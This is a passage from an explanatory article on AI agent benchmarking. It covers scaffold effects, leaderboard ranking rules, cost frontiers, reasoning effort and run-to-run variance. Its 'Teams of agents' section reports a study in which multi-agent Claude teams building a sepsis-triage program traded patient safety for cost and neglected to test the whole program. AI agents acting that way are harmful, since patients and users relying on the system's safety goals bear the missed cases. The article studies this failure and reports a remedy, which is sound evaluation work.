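These results don't contradict HAL's large gaps. Liu and Han compared mature products on work that all three were built for, and mostly used much newer models, whereas HAL's comparisons included combinations that barely worked. Liu and Han cite another study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Most plausibly, a bad match or a faulty connection can ruin a score, while the choice between good scaffolds usually matters little for coding. There is no comparable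 evidence that the differences have shrunk for web browsing.

### Which scaffold should a leaderboard use?

A leaderboard can test every model in one scaffold, test each model in its developer's own scaffold, or test every model in every scaffold. The right choice depends on whether the leaderboard is meant to rank models or complete agents.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalyzed HAL's data to find out which of these rankings it supports. They define reliability as the squared correlation between the measured scores and the scores that would result from averaging over all similar test conditions. A value of 1 means that the particular conditions had no influence on the ranking. For a ranking of models, the formula is:

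reliability = M / (M + P/s + T/t + R/(s × t))

M is how much the models differ in general ability. P is how much particular scaffolds help or hurt particular models, and T is the same for particular tasks. R is the remaining randomness, s is the number of scaffolds, and t is the number of tasks. Adding tasks reduces T/t and R/(s × t) but not P/s.

Suppose that M, P and T are all 1, and R is 3.29, as in the researchers' statistical model. A tester with 100 attempts per model could divide them in several ways.

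| Test | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks in one scaffold | 0.49 |
| 50 tasks in two scaffolds | 0.64 |
| 25 tasks in four scaffolds | 0.76 |
| Unlimited tasks in one scaffold | 0.50 |

In this invented case, moving half of the attempts to a second scaffold helps far more than any number of extra tasks. Hardy and colleagues find a similar pattern in HAL's real data, where they estimate that adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. Across the nine benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranges from 0.15 (Online Mind2Web) to 0.84. For rankings of complete agents, it ranges from 0.94 to 0.99, because the scaffold is then part of what the ranking compares. The estimates for models are rough because most benchmarks have only two scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between scaffolds is 0.15, with a 95% interval from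 nearly 0 to 0.58.

Using one scaffold for every model is the agent version of HELM's single prompt and has the same advantages. But the choice of scaffold may also determine which model wins, as on Online Mind2Web. A minimal scaffold reduces this risk because it contains less that could favor one model. There is good evidence that this works for software repair. On Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code scored within 0.2 points of each other when averaged over four models.

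Testing each model in its developer's own scaffold is closer to what customers buy and usually closer to the model's best performance. The advantage may be small, though. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% of tasks in Claude Code and about 93% in each of the other two scaffolds. The main drawback is that comparing agents built on different models can't show whether the model or the scaffold caused a difference, as *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, points out. Developers can also tune their scaffolds to a benchmark, and the products change constantly. Liu and Han cite a count of more than two releases a day for popular coding scaffolds, so a score without a version number soon loses its meaning.

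Running every model with every scaffold would answer both questions, but hardly anyone could afford it. HAL's data now include 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning level as a separate model. That allows 702 combinations per benchmark, though many would be pointless because the scaffold was made for a different kind of task. The most combinations in the data for any benchmark is 56, for CORE-Bench Hard.

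An average over all scaffolds is also hard to interpret. It would include o3's zero in the generalist scaffold, although nobody who knew about that score would use the two together. As with prompts, buyers and safety testers care more about a model's best result than about its average. The average is mainly useful to developers who want their model to work in scaffolds they haven't seen.

Complete agents are the better default for a public leaderboard, with the scaffold and its version listed next to the model. If the organizers also want to say which model is better, they should run the leading models in two or three good scaffolds, including the developers' own, using fewer tasks if necessary to stay within budget. If the models' ranking changes from one scaffold to another, the organizers shouldn't name a winner.

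### Teams of agents

Some systems contain several agents that divide the work. Testing one agent alone would take far fewer resources than testing the whole team, but the result may not hold for the team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. Each team had a project manager, who split up the task, and eight programmers, who each wrote one part.

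In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose the numbers so that no program could meet both goals, and measured which one the agents favoured. They ran most combinations of model and team structure about 30 times.

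With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A tester could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the single agent's score or from the same team's behaviour on the other task.

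The team scored lower on safety but generally saved more money, and because these goals conflict, its work wasn't necessarily worse overall. But a hospital that had tested only the single agent would have badly misjudged how many patients the team's program would miss.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members kept to their own part of the program, tested the whole less often, and were less likely to fix problems they found. After the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the single agents' average advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. However, another Claude model, which knew how each run had ended, labelled these behaviours in the transcripts. That knowledge may have influenced its labels, even though it had to support them with quotations. The link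 was weaker on the news task, and clear only for Opus 4.7.

Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone and to give one programmer responsibility for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents.

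The model, the task and most of the tools stayed the same in these comparisons, so the division of roles must count as part of the scaffold. HAL's interface could in principle accommodate a team, because `run(input)` only has to return an answer, however many agents worked on it. The logs would also need to record which agent did what. Otherwise, a tester could see that no agent had checked the whole program but not which agent was responsible for doing so. Each team in the study used a single Claude model throughout, so it's unclear how large the gap would be for other developers' models or for mixed teams.

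## Rankings, averages and cost frontiers

Testing several models on several benchmarks produces a table of scores, but most leaderboard readers want to know which model is best. Unless one model has the top score on every benchmark, the answer depends on the rule for combining scores, and two sensible rules can put different models first.

### Mean win rate

HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate. On each scenario, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats. The mean win rate is the average of these shares:

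mean win rate = average over scenarios of (other models beaten / number of other models)

This rule is attractive because it doesn't need a common scale. Nobody knows how many points of word overlap on a summary are worth one point of accuracy on yes/no questions, but a higher score is better on both. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rule produces the same ranking as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower.

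Here are invented scores for four models.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean win rate, A and B only | Mean win rate, all four | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 71 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 70.7 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 75 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 75.0 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 70 | – | 0.44 | 56.7 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 65 | – | 0.11 | 48.3 |

With only A and B on the leaderboard, A wins two of the three scenarios and comes first. Adding C and D, which are worse than B on every scenario, puts B first even though A's and B's scores have not changed. B now beats two of its three rivals on scenarios 1 and 2, so its win rate on each rises from 0 to 0.67. A's win rate on scenario 3 stays at 0 because it loses to C and D as well as to B.

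### Benchmarks as elections

Zhang and Hardt (2024) analyze this problem in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* using social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. Mean win rate lacks independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the order of models A and B can depend on other models.

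Replacing mean win rate with a cleverer voting rule only moves the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent ranking whatever the voters' own rankings are.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, the result has X above Y.
- No single voter always determines the result.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how each voter ranks those two.

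Mean win rate fails the last condition. Majority voting on each pair of models meets it, since A beats B on two of three scenarios regardless of which other models are included. But majority voting fails the first condition, as Gordienko and colleagues show with HELM's results for formal logic, one of the 57 MMLU subjects.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
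| Time in seconds (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Length of answer in bytes (lower is better) | 1.17 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another on two of the three metrics, so a majority vote across the metrics doesn't produce a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles among measures of accuracy and efficiency in 51 of the 57 subjects.

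They also tested how adding one model affects a leaderboard. For each subject, they ranked 15 of the most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added a sixteenth. In 44 subjects, at least one addition changed the order of the existing models. In world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. Llama 2 was less accurate than all the others, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's.

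These counts show that the problem exists, but they probably exaggerate its importance. The formal logic example has only three voters, and one of them is answer length, although most of the answers are a single letter. Hardly anyone would give a difference of 0.17 bytes the same weight as 25 points of accuracy. Reversals may also become rare with more voters. *Better than Average* (2021), which treated each test item as a voter and used a different rule for combining votes, found no reversals in its data with more than 10 items. HELM's leaderboards have had between five and 16 scenarios, which is near the range where reversals are still a concern.

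Zhang and Hardt looked at eleven win-rate benchmarks, including HELM's rankings for accuracy, fairness and robustness. They took the top fifth of the models in each and searched the rest for the additions that would most change the order. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one model moved at least half the distance between first and last place. That would be six places in a top group of 13, about a fifth of HELM's 67 models. This is a worst case, since organizers don't normally choose new models to disrupt the ranking. But a developer with an interest in the result might, if it can submit as many models as it likes.

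Zhang and Hardt also found that benchmarks whose tasks disagree more about the models have less stable overall rankings. The correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.61 for win-rate benchmarks and 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores. For the second kind, they measured instability by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This pulls the models' scores on the task closer together without changing their expected order, so the task has less influence on the average. On a version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard with 100 models, these replacements could move a model about 45 places while leaving at least half of every task's answers correct.

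This trade-off is awkward for holistic evaluation, which deliberately uses tests that differ from one another, but some of it is unavoidable. Any sensible rule will preserve an order that every test agrees on, but when the tests disagree, the ranking must depend on how much weight each test gets. An unstable ranking can therefore be a sign that the models have different strengths, in which case a reader learns more from the separate scores.

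Real benchmarks don't produce every possible pattern of rankings, which also leaves a way around Arrow's theorem. Gordienko and colleagues examine several patterns for which majority voting works, of which single-peakedness is the easiest to picture. It holds when the models can be placed in a line, for example from smallest to largest, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. The smallest model might rank highest on speed and the largest on accuracy. Majority voting then has no cycles, and adding a model can't reverse the order of two others. The researchers tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures from HELM's version of MMLU, and the pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them (41%). Organizers could check for this pattern before publishing a ranking, but they would need another rule when it doesn't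 hold.

### Mean scores

Stanford CRFM switched from win rates to mean scores with HELM Capabilities in 2025, and its later leaderboards, including *HELM Arabic* (2025), also report means. A model's mean score changes only if one of its own scores changes. In the invented example, B has 75.0 and A has 70.7 whether or not C and D are included. This stability is a good reason to prefer the mean, and probably part of why Stanford switched.

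*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes ranking by averages as implicitly utilitarian. A large gain on one task can make up for small losses on several others, just as a utilitarian would let a large benefit to one person outweigh small harms to others. B's 15-point lead on scenario 3 outweighs its two 1-point deficits. That seems right if a point is worth the same on every scenario, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether it is.

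If the tester had measured scenario 3 on a scale with numbers a tenth as large, A would have scored 6.0 and B 7.5. The mean would be 52.7 for A and 52.5 for B. A would come first because of the change in units, but the win rates would stay the same.

HELM Long Context has this problem. Stanford CRFM averaged scores from five tests that use different metrics. Scores on questions that require combining facts from several passages ranged from 0.35 to 0.70, while word-overlap scores for summaries of novels ranged only from 0.110 to 0.176. Moving from last place to first therefore adds 0.07 to a model's overall mean on the question test, but only 0.013 on the summary test. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the best summary score but came eighth of eleven models overall.

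Ranking by mean win rate would give each test equal influence. The win rates below are calculated from Stanford's published scores, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 0.70 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1 is clearly first by both mean score and win rate, but the models in second and fifth place by mean score swap places by win rate. Win rates also have a weakness, because they depend on which models are on the leaderboard. If these five were the only ones, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash would tie. Each test had 100 items, so one more correct answer on a single test adds 0.002 to the mean score, and GPT-4.1 mini's lead over Gemini is equivalent to one or two answers. The only safe conclusion from the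 table is that GPT-4.1 did best and the next four were close together.

Some organizers rescale scores before averaging them. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes how the Open LLM Leaderboard accounted for random guessing:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − guessing score) / (highest possible score − guessing score)

Rescaling sets the score for guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 100. A model that gets 60% on yes/no questions has a rescaled score of 20, because guessing would give 50%. With four options per question, the same 60% becomes 47. Rescaling is a clear improvement for multiple-choice tests, but it helps much less with summaries, where random text already scores close to zero and even an excellent summary scores far below the maximum.

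A plain average also requires every model to answer the same questions, or at least equally hard ones. The Rasch model, which comes from the theory of human exams, relaxes this requirement by estimating an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Language models can be ranked with a formula that assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each question. It gives a model a 50% chance of answering correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is higher by 1. Stanford CRFM fitted this formula to 183 language models and more than 78,000 questions from five HELM leaderboards. When the models had all answered the same questions, the formula ranked them in the same order as their average scores did. Its ability estimates remain comparable even if one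 model answers mostly easy questions and another mostly hard ones. But it gives each model only one ability, so it fits badly if one model is better at law and another at mathematics.

### Cost as a measure for agents

For language models, HELM measured efficiency mainly by energy and running time. HAL measures what an agent costs in dollars. With separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes, the basic calculation is:

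cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

At the September 2025 prices that Kapoor and colleagues used, an agent that reads 400,000 tokens and writes 20,000 during a task would cost $7.50 to run with Claude Opus 4.1, $0.70 with GPT-5 and about $0.05 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. But price lists alone are a poor guide to an agent's cost, because one agent may use many times more tokens than another for the same task.

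Ranking agents by score alone can hide large differences in cost. On SciCode, the test of scientific programming, two agents share the top score on HAL's leaderboard, 9.2%, or six of the 65 tasks. OpenAI's o3 with tools cost $111.11 for the whole benchmark. The smaller o4-mini, at low reasoning effort and without tools, cost $1.74.

To combine accuracy and cost in one score, a leaderboard would need a dollar value for each point of accuracy, and that value depends on the task. An extra point may be worth thousands of dollars to a company that uses the agent to find errors in contracts, and almost nothing to someone looking for a restaurant.

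### The Pareto frontier

Reporting the Pareto frontier postpones this decision. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The frontier consists of the agents that no other agent dominates. Here are the three most accurate agents on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard for AssistantBench, the web research benchmark.

| Agent (all in the Browser-Use scaffold) | Accuracy | Cost of all 33 tasks | Cost per task |
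|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 28.1% | $9.22 | $0.28 |
| o3, medium reasoning | 38.8% | $15.15 | $0.46 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 35.2% | $41.69 | $1.26 |

o3 is more accurate than GPT-5 and costs less, so it dominates GPT-5. Neither of the other two dominates the other, because o3 is more accurate and o4-mini is cheaper. Of these three agents, a buyer who cares only about accuracy and cost can rule out GPT-5 without deciding how to weigh the two.

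Dominance between two agents is also independent of the other agents in the comparison, unlike mean win rate. A new agent can push o3 or GPT-5 off the frontier, but it can't change whether o3 dominates GPT-5.

The frontier doesn't choose between o4-mini and o3, so the buyer still has to. Suppose that whenever the agent fails, a person does the task for $5, and that spotting a failure costs nothing. Treating accuracy as the share of tasks solved, the expected cost per task is $3.87 with o4-mini ($0.28 plus 71.9% of $5) and $3.52 with o3. GPT-5 would cost $4.50, still less than the $5 for having a person do everything. The best choice changes with the price of the human work:

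- below about $1 per task, use no agent
- between about $1 and $1.68, use o4-mini
- above $1.68, use o3

GPT-5 is not the best choice of the three, whatever the price. In practice, checking an agent's work can easily cost more than running the agent, which makes accuracy even more valuable.

The method becomes less useful as the number of measures grows. An agent that is best on any one measure, however minor, can't be dominated unless another agent ties with it on that measure. In the formal logic example, all three models are on the frontier, because GPT-4 is the most accurate, Qwen1.5 the fastest and GPT-3.5 the briefest. With HELM's seven groups of metrics, a frontier could easily include most of the models. The method works best with two or three measures that the buyer cares about.

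### Mixing agents

HAL draws its frontier as a convex hull, which connects the best agents with straight lines and leaves out any agent that falls below them. This is justified because a user can reach any point on a line, on average, by choosing at random between the two agents it connects, in the right proportion. Someone who tosses a coin to give each AssistantBench task to o4-mini or o3 can expect an accuracy of about 33.5% for about $12.19, halfway between the two agents.

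This is a stricter test than dominance. Suppose a fourth agent is 31% accurate and costs $13. o4-mini is less accurate and o3 is more expensive, so neither dominates it. But a user who sent 64% of tasks to o3 and the rest to o4-mini would get about 35% accuracy for the same $13, so HAL would leave the fourth agent off its frontier.

Kapoor and colleagues also include a point with zero accuracy and zero cost, since a user can always decide not to run an agent. An ordinary Pareto frontier includes the cheapest agent however bad it is, because no other agent costs less. With the zero point, a cheap agent is left off the frontier if a more expensive one solves more tasks per dollar. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% for $87.16 before the manual corrections, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.2% for $68.33. Running Opus on 78% of the tasks and skipping the rest would give 61.0% for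 the price of Sonnet, so Sonnet only just stays on the frontier.

Random mixing is reasonable for many similar tasks when only the total matters, such as labelling a million old documents on a fixed budget. It makes little sense for a single important task, because the user gets one agent's result rather than the average. It is also hard to defend in customer service, because two people with the same request would get help of different quality for no reason. Skipping tasks is not an option if every customer needs an answer.

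Even where mixing agents is acceptable, choosing between them at random is rarely best. A company could send easy tasks to the cheap agent, or try the cheap agent first and use the expensive one only if the first answer fails a test. Either approach can do better than HAL's straight line if the company can recognize easy tasks or wrong answers cheaply.

The hull has a better justification that doesn't involve mixing. If every solved task is worth the same amount, each agent at a corner of the hull is the best choice for some amount, and agents below the hull never are. The three price ranges for AssistantBench correspond to the zero point, o4-mini and o3. An agent below the hull can still be the right choice for a buyer with a hard spending limit. With a budget of $14 and no mixing, the imaginary fourth agent would be the most accurate one available.

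### HAL's cost findings

In the 2025 study, the most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, was on the frontier of accuracy and cost in only one of nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard. It cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier of a given benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it most often, in seven benchmarks. GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort were on it in four each, and DeepSeek R1 in none.

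A place on the frontier is weak evidence that a model suits a user who needs a high success rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash had seven places, but it cost less than a hundredth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.1, so it could reach the frontier while failing many tasks that other models solved.

Scaffolds affected cost as well as accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only about two points. The ninefold cost difference could come from either the model or the scaffold. The generalist scaffold was cheaper than the specialized one in 20 of 24 comparisons, but it was generally less accurate on those benchmarks.

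The frontier also depends on whether the tester counts dollars or tokens. When Kapoor and colleagues replaced dollars with tokens, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks instead of one. It often used tokens efficiently, but Anthropic charged a lot for them. On six of the nine benchmarks, the more accurate agents tended to use more tokens.

Prices also change faster than abilities. The price of o3 fell by 80% between its release and HAL's study. At the original price, the AssistantBench run that cost $15.15 would have cost about $76. o3 would have been more expensive than GPT-5 and would no longer have dominated it, and all three agents in the table would have been on the frontier. A published frontier in dollars therefore needs a date. If the leaderboard also gives token counts, as HAL does, readers can recalculate the costs when prices change. Token counts alone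 can't replace dollars, because a small model's tokens are usually much cheaper than a large model's.

New models also move the frontier. On GAIA, HAL's benchmark of web research questions, Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, scored 68.5% for $562 at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a month later, scored 74.5% for $178 without the high-effort setting. The team's early conclusions became outdated just as quickly. In a post of August 8, 2025, collected on Princeton University's *Insights* page, the team reported that GPT-5 was cost-effective but had not topped any agent leaderboard. GPT-5 now leads on two of HAL's nine benchmarks, Online Mind2Web and USACO (a set of programming contest problems).

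HAL's newest cost figures are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, from late 2025. They are too old to help choose among the models of late 2026. The finding that a higher price often buys no extra accuracy may well still hold, but HAL won't provide evidence on newer models while its updates are paused. In Liu and Han's tests of coding agents, the scaffold could change a model's cost much more than its accuracy, which suggests that cost still needs to be measured separately.

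### Does more reasoning pay?

HAL found that higher reasoning effort often didn't improve accuracy. It compared lower and higher effort for four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. In 21 of 36 comparisons with the same scaffold and benchmark, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy.

The paper's abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 of 36 comparisons behind that claim include ties. If effort made no difference, chance would produce an equal or lower score in at least 18 of the 36. The result is therefore good evidence against a large and consistent benefit, but weak evidence of harm.

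Many of the individual differences are also small. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which HAL tested later, scored 72% at high effort and 68% without it, a difference of two tasks out of 50. On GAIA, the same model scored lower at high effort, 70.9% compared with 74.5%, a difference of six tasks out of 165.

"High" effort was also a modest setting by current standards. For the Claude models it allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens, the default in the software library that HAL used, so the finding may not hold for models that can reason for much longer. An agent can also think by writing notes to itself or by trying something and looking at the result, which may leave less for a separate reasoning step to add.

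More reasoning effort did raise scores on some tasks. On USACO, o4-mini scored 53.1% at low effort for $24.60 and 64.8% at high effort for $77.28, a gain of 11.7 points at about $4.50 per point. This seems plausible, since contest problems depend more on working out a method than on finding information. Because paying for more reasoning would have wasted money on many of HAL's tests, it makes sense to test both settings on the intended task.

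### An index or a profile?

A single number may still be the right summary for some purposes, because a buyer, a researcher and a regulator need different things from the same table.

An overall index is useful to a buyer mainly for drawing up a shortlist. The buyer knows things that leaderboard organizers can't, such as how often the work will involve long documents and what a mistake costs. Once five or six models remain, scores on the tasks most like the buyer's own, together with the cost per task, are therefore much more informative than an average that includes olympiad mathematics. A company that can say what a solved task is worth doesn't need the whole cost frontier, because it can calculate which agent is best.

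Researchers who study progress over several years have a better reason to use an index. Individual benchmarks are replaced as models master them, so no single one covers the whole period. Epoch AI combines benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, and reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. This comparison would be hard to make from separate scores. The index is of little use for finding out why models fail, since a gain in programming can hide a loss in reading long texts.

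Regulators have the most reason to distrust averages, because a good score on one property can offset a dangerous score on another. Suppose that scenario 3 in the invented example tests whether a model refuses to help with serious crimes, and that the law requires a score of 70. Model A scores 60 and fails. If the law required an average of 70 across the three scenarios instead, A would pass with 70.7 because of its results on the other two. A Pareto frontier wouldn't help either, since a model can be on the frontier because it is cheap. Safety requirements work better with a separate minimum for each property. Somebody still has to choose the minimums, but the public can then debate that choice, which an index would hide in its weights.

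## Variation between identical runs

A required minimum score of 70 only works if a model stays on the same side of it from one run to the next. A model that scores 69 on Monday and 71 on Tuesday passes or fails depending on the day it is tested. Rankings have the same problem, because adjacent models on a leaderboard are often only a point or two apart. HAL ran each agent once per benchmark, so its scores alone can't show how much the results would change in a second run.

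### Two sources of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the error in a benchmark score into two parts. One comes from the choice of tasks: a benchmark of 50 software bugs is a sample of all the bugs its designers could have picked, and another 50 might have been easier. The other comes from the agent, which may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If the agent attempts each of n tasks K times, then

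variance of the score = V/n + W/(n × K)

V is how much the agent's success rate varies between tasks, and W is the average variance of repeated attempts at the same task. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

Repeating attempts reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Making two attempts at every task instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and making four cuts it by half, but repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds. On a 50-task benchmark, the standard error would be 7.1 percentage points after one run and would approach 4.1 points as the number of runs grows.

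Only the variation between attempts matters for a claim that one agent beats another on these particular 50 tasks. For a claim that it is better at repairing software, the variation between tasks matters too, and even then the formula assumes that the designers drew the tasks at random, which they rarely do.

Small benchmarks also need a different formula for the confidence interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the usual interval has zero width, as if the model's true accuracy were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 84% to 100% for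 the same result.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

Two identical runs often produce different text even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. This happens because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

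Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, explains why the order changes. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the batch size. A tester's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and all later text then builds on a different token.

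The company asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a separate speed test, this change increased the time from 26 to 42 seconds. Testers who use a model through a company's interface can't make this change themselves. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that different hardware can also change the results.

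Making a model deterministic doesn't necessarily make its score more informative. Suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true/false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature 0, it would always get the questions above 50% right and the rest wrong. The variance within questions (W) would fall from 1/6 to zero, but the variance between questions (V) would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total would stay the same. Repeating the questions could then no longer reduce the error. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

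### 60,000 attempts at repairing software

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' results vary between runs. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE's developers had used to train it. Each of these six agents ran at temperature 0 and at the model developer's recommended temperature, which ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 across the models. The researchers ran all 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 rollouts and 1.88 million tool calls.

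The table shows the average score over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
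| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at the recommended temperature scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who ran this agent once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a five-point improvement.

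Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation for any of the six agents. The standard deviation rose for four of them, but the increases may be chance because ten runs give only a rough estimate. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE's average by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

DeepSWE's result in R2E-Gym also shows how much error comes from the agent and how much from the choice of tasks. The 1.5-point variation between runs comes from the agent alone, since the tasks stayed the same. The total standard error for a score of 34.4% on 500 tasks is 2.1 points. Variances add, so the choice of tasks must also contribute about 1.5 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the total standard error from 2.1 to about 1.6 points.

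Runs of the same agent on the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the trace. For DeepSWE in nano-agent, the median position of the first different token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later inserted the code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

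Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to this small difference in wording. That is plausible, but one pair of runs can't prove it. Many early differences in wording must be harmless, since the agents' overall scores varied by only a few points. Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the first difference but didn't make the scores steadier, so the position of the first different token is a poor guide to how much the results will vary.

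### pass@k and pass^k

With several attempts per task, a tester can report more than an average. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has attempted a task m times and succeeded c times, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The formulas count the possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain at least one success, or only successes. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

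Suppose that an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts at a task.

| k | Groups of k attempts | All fail | All succeed | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 45 | 6 | 15 | 87% | 33% |
| 3 | 120 | 4 | 20 | 97% | 17% |
| 5 | 252 | 0 | 6 | 100% | 2% |

The last row shows 100% because the agent has only four recorded failures, so any group of five recorded runs includes at least one success. The agent could still fail five times in a row in new runs.

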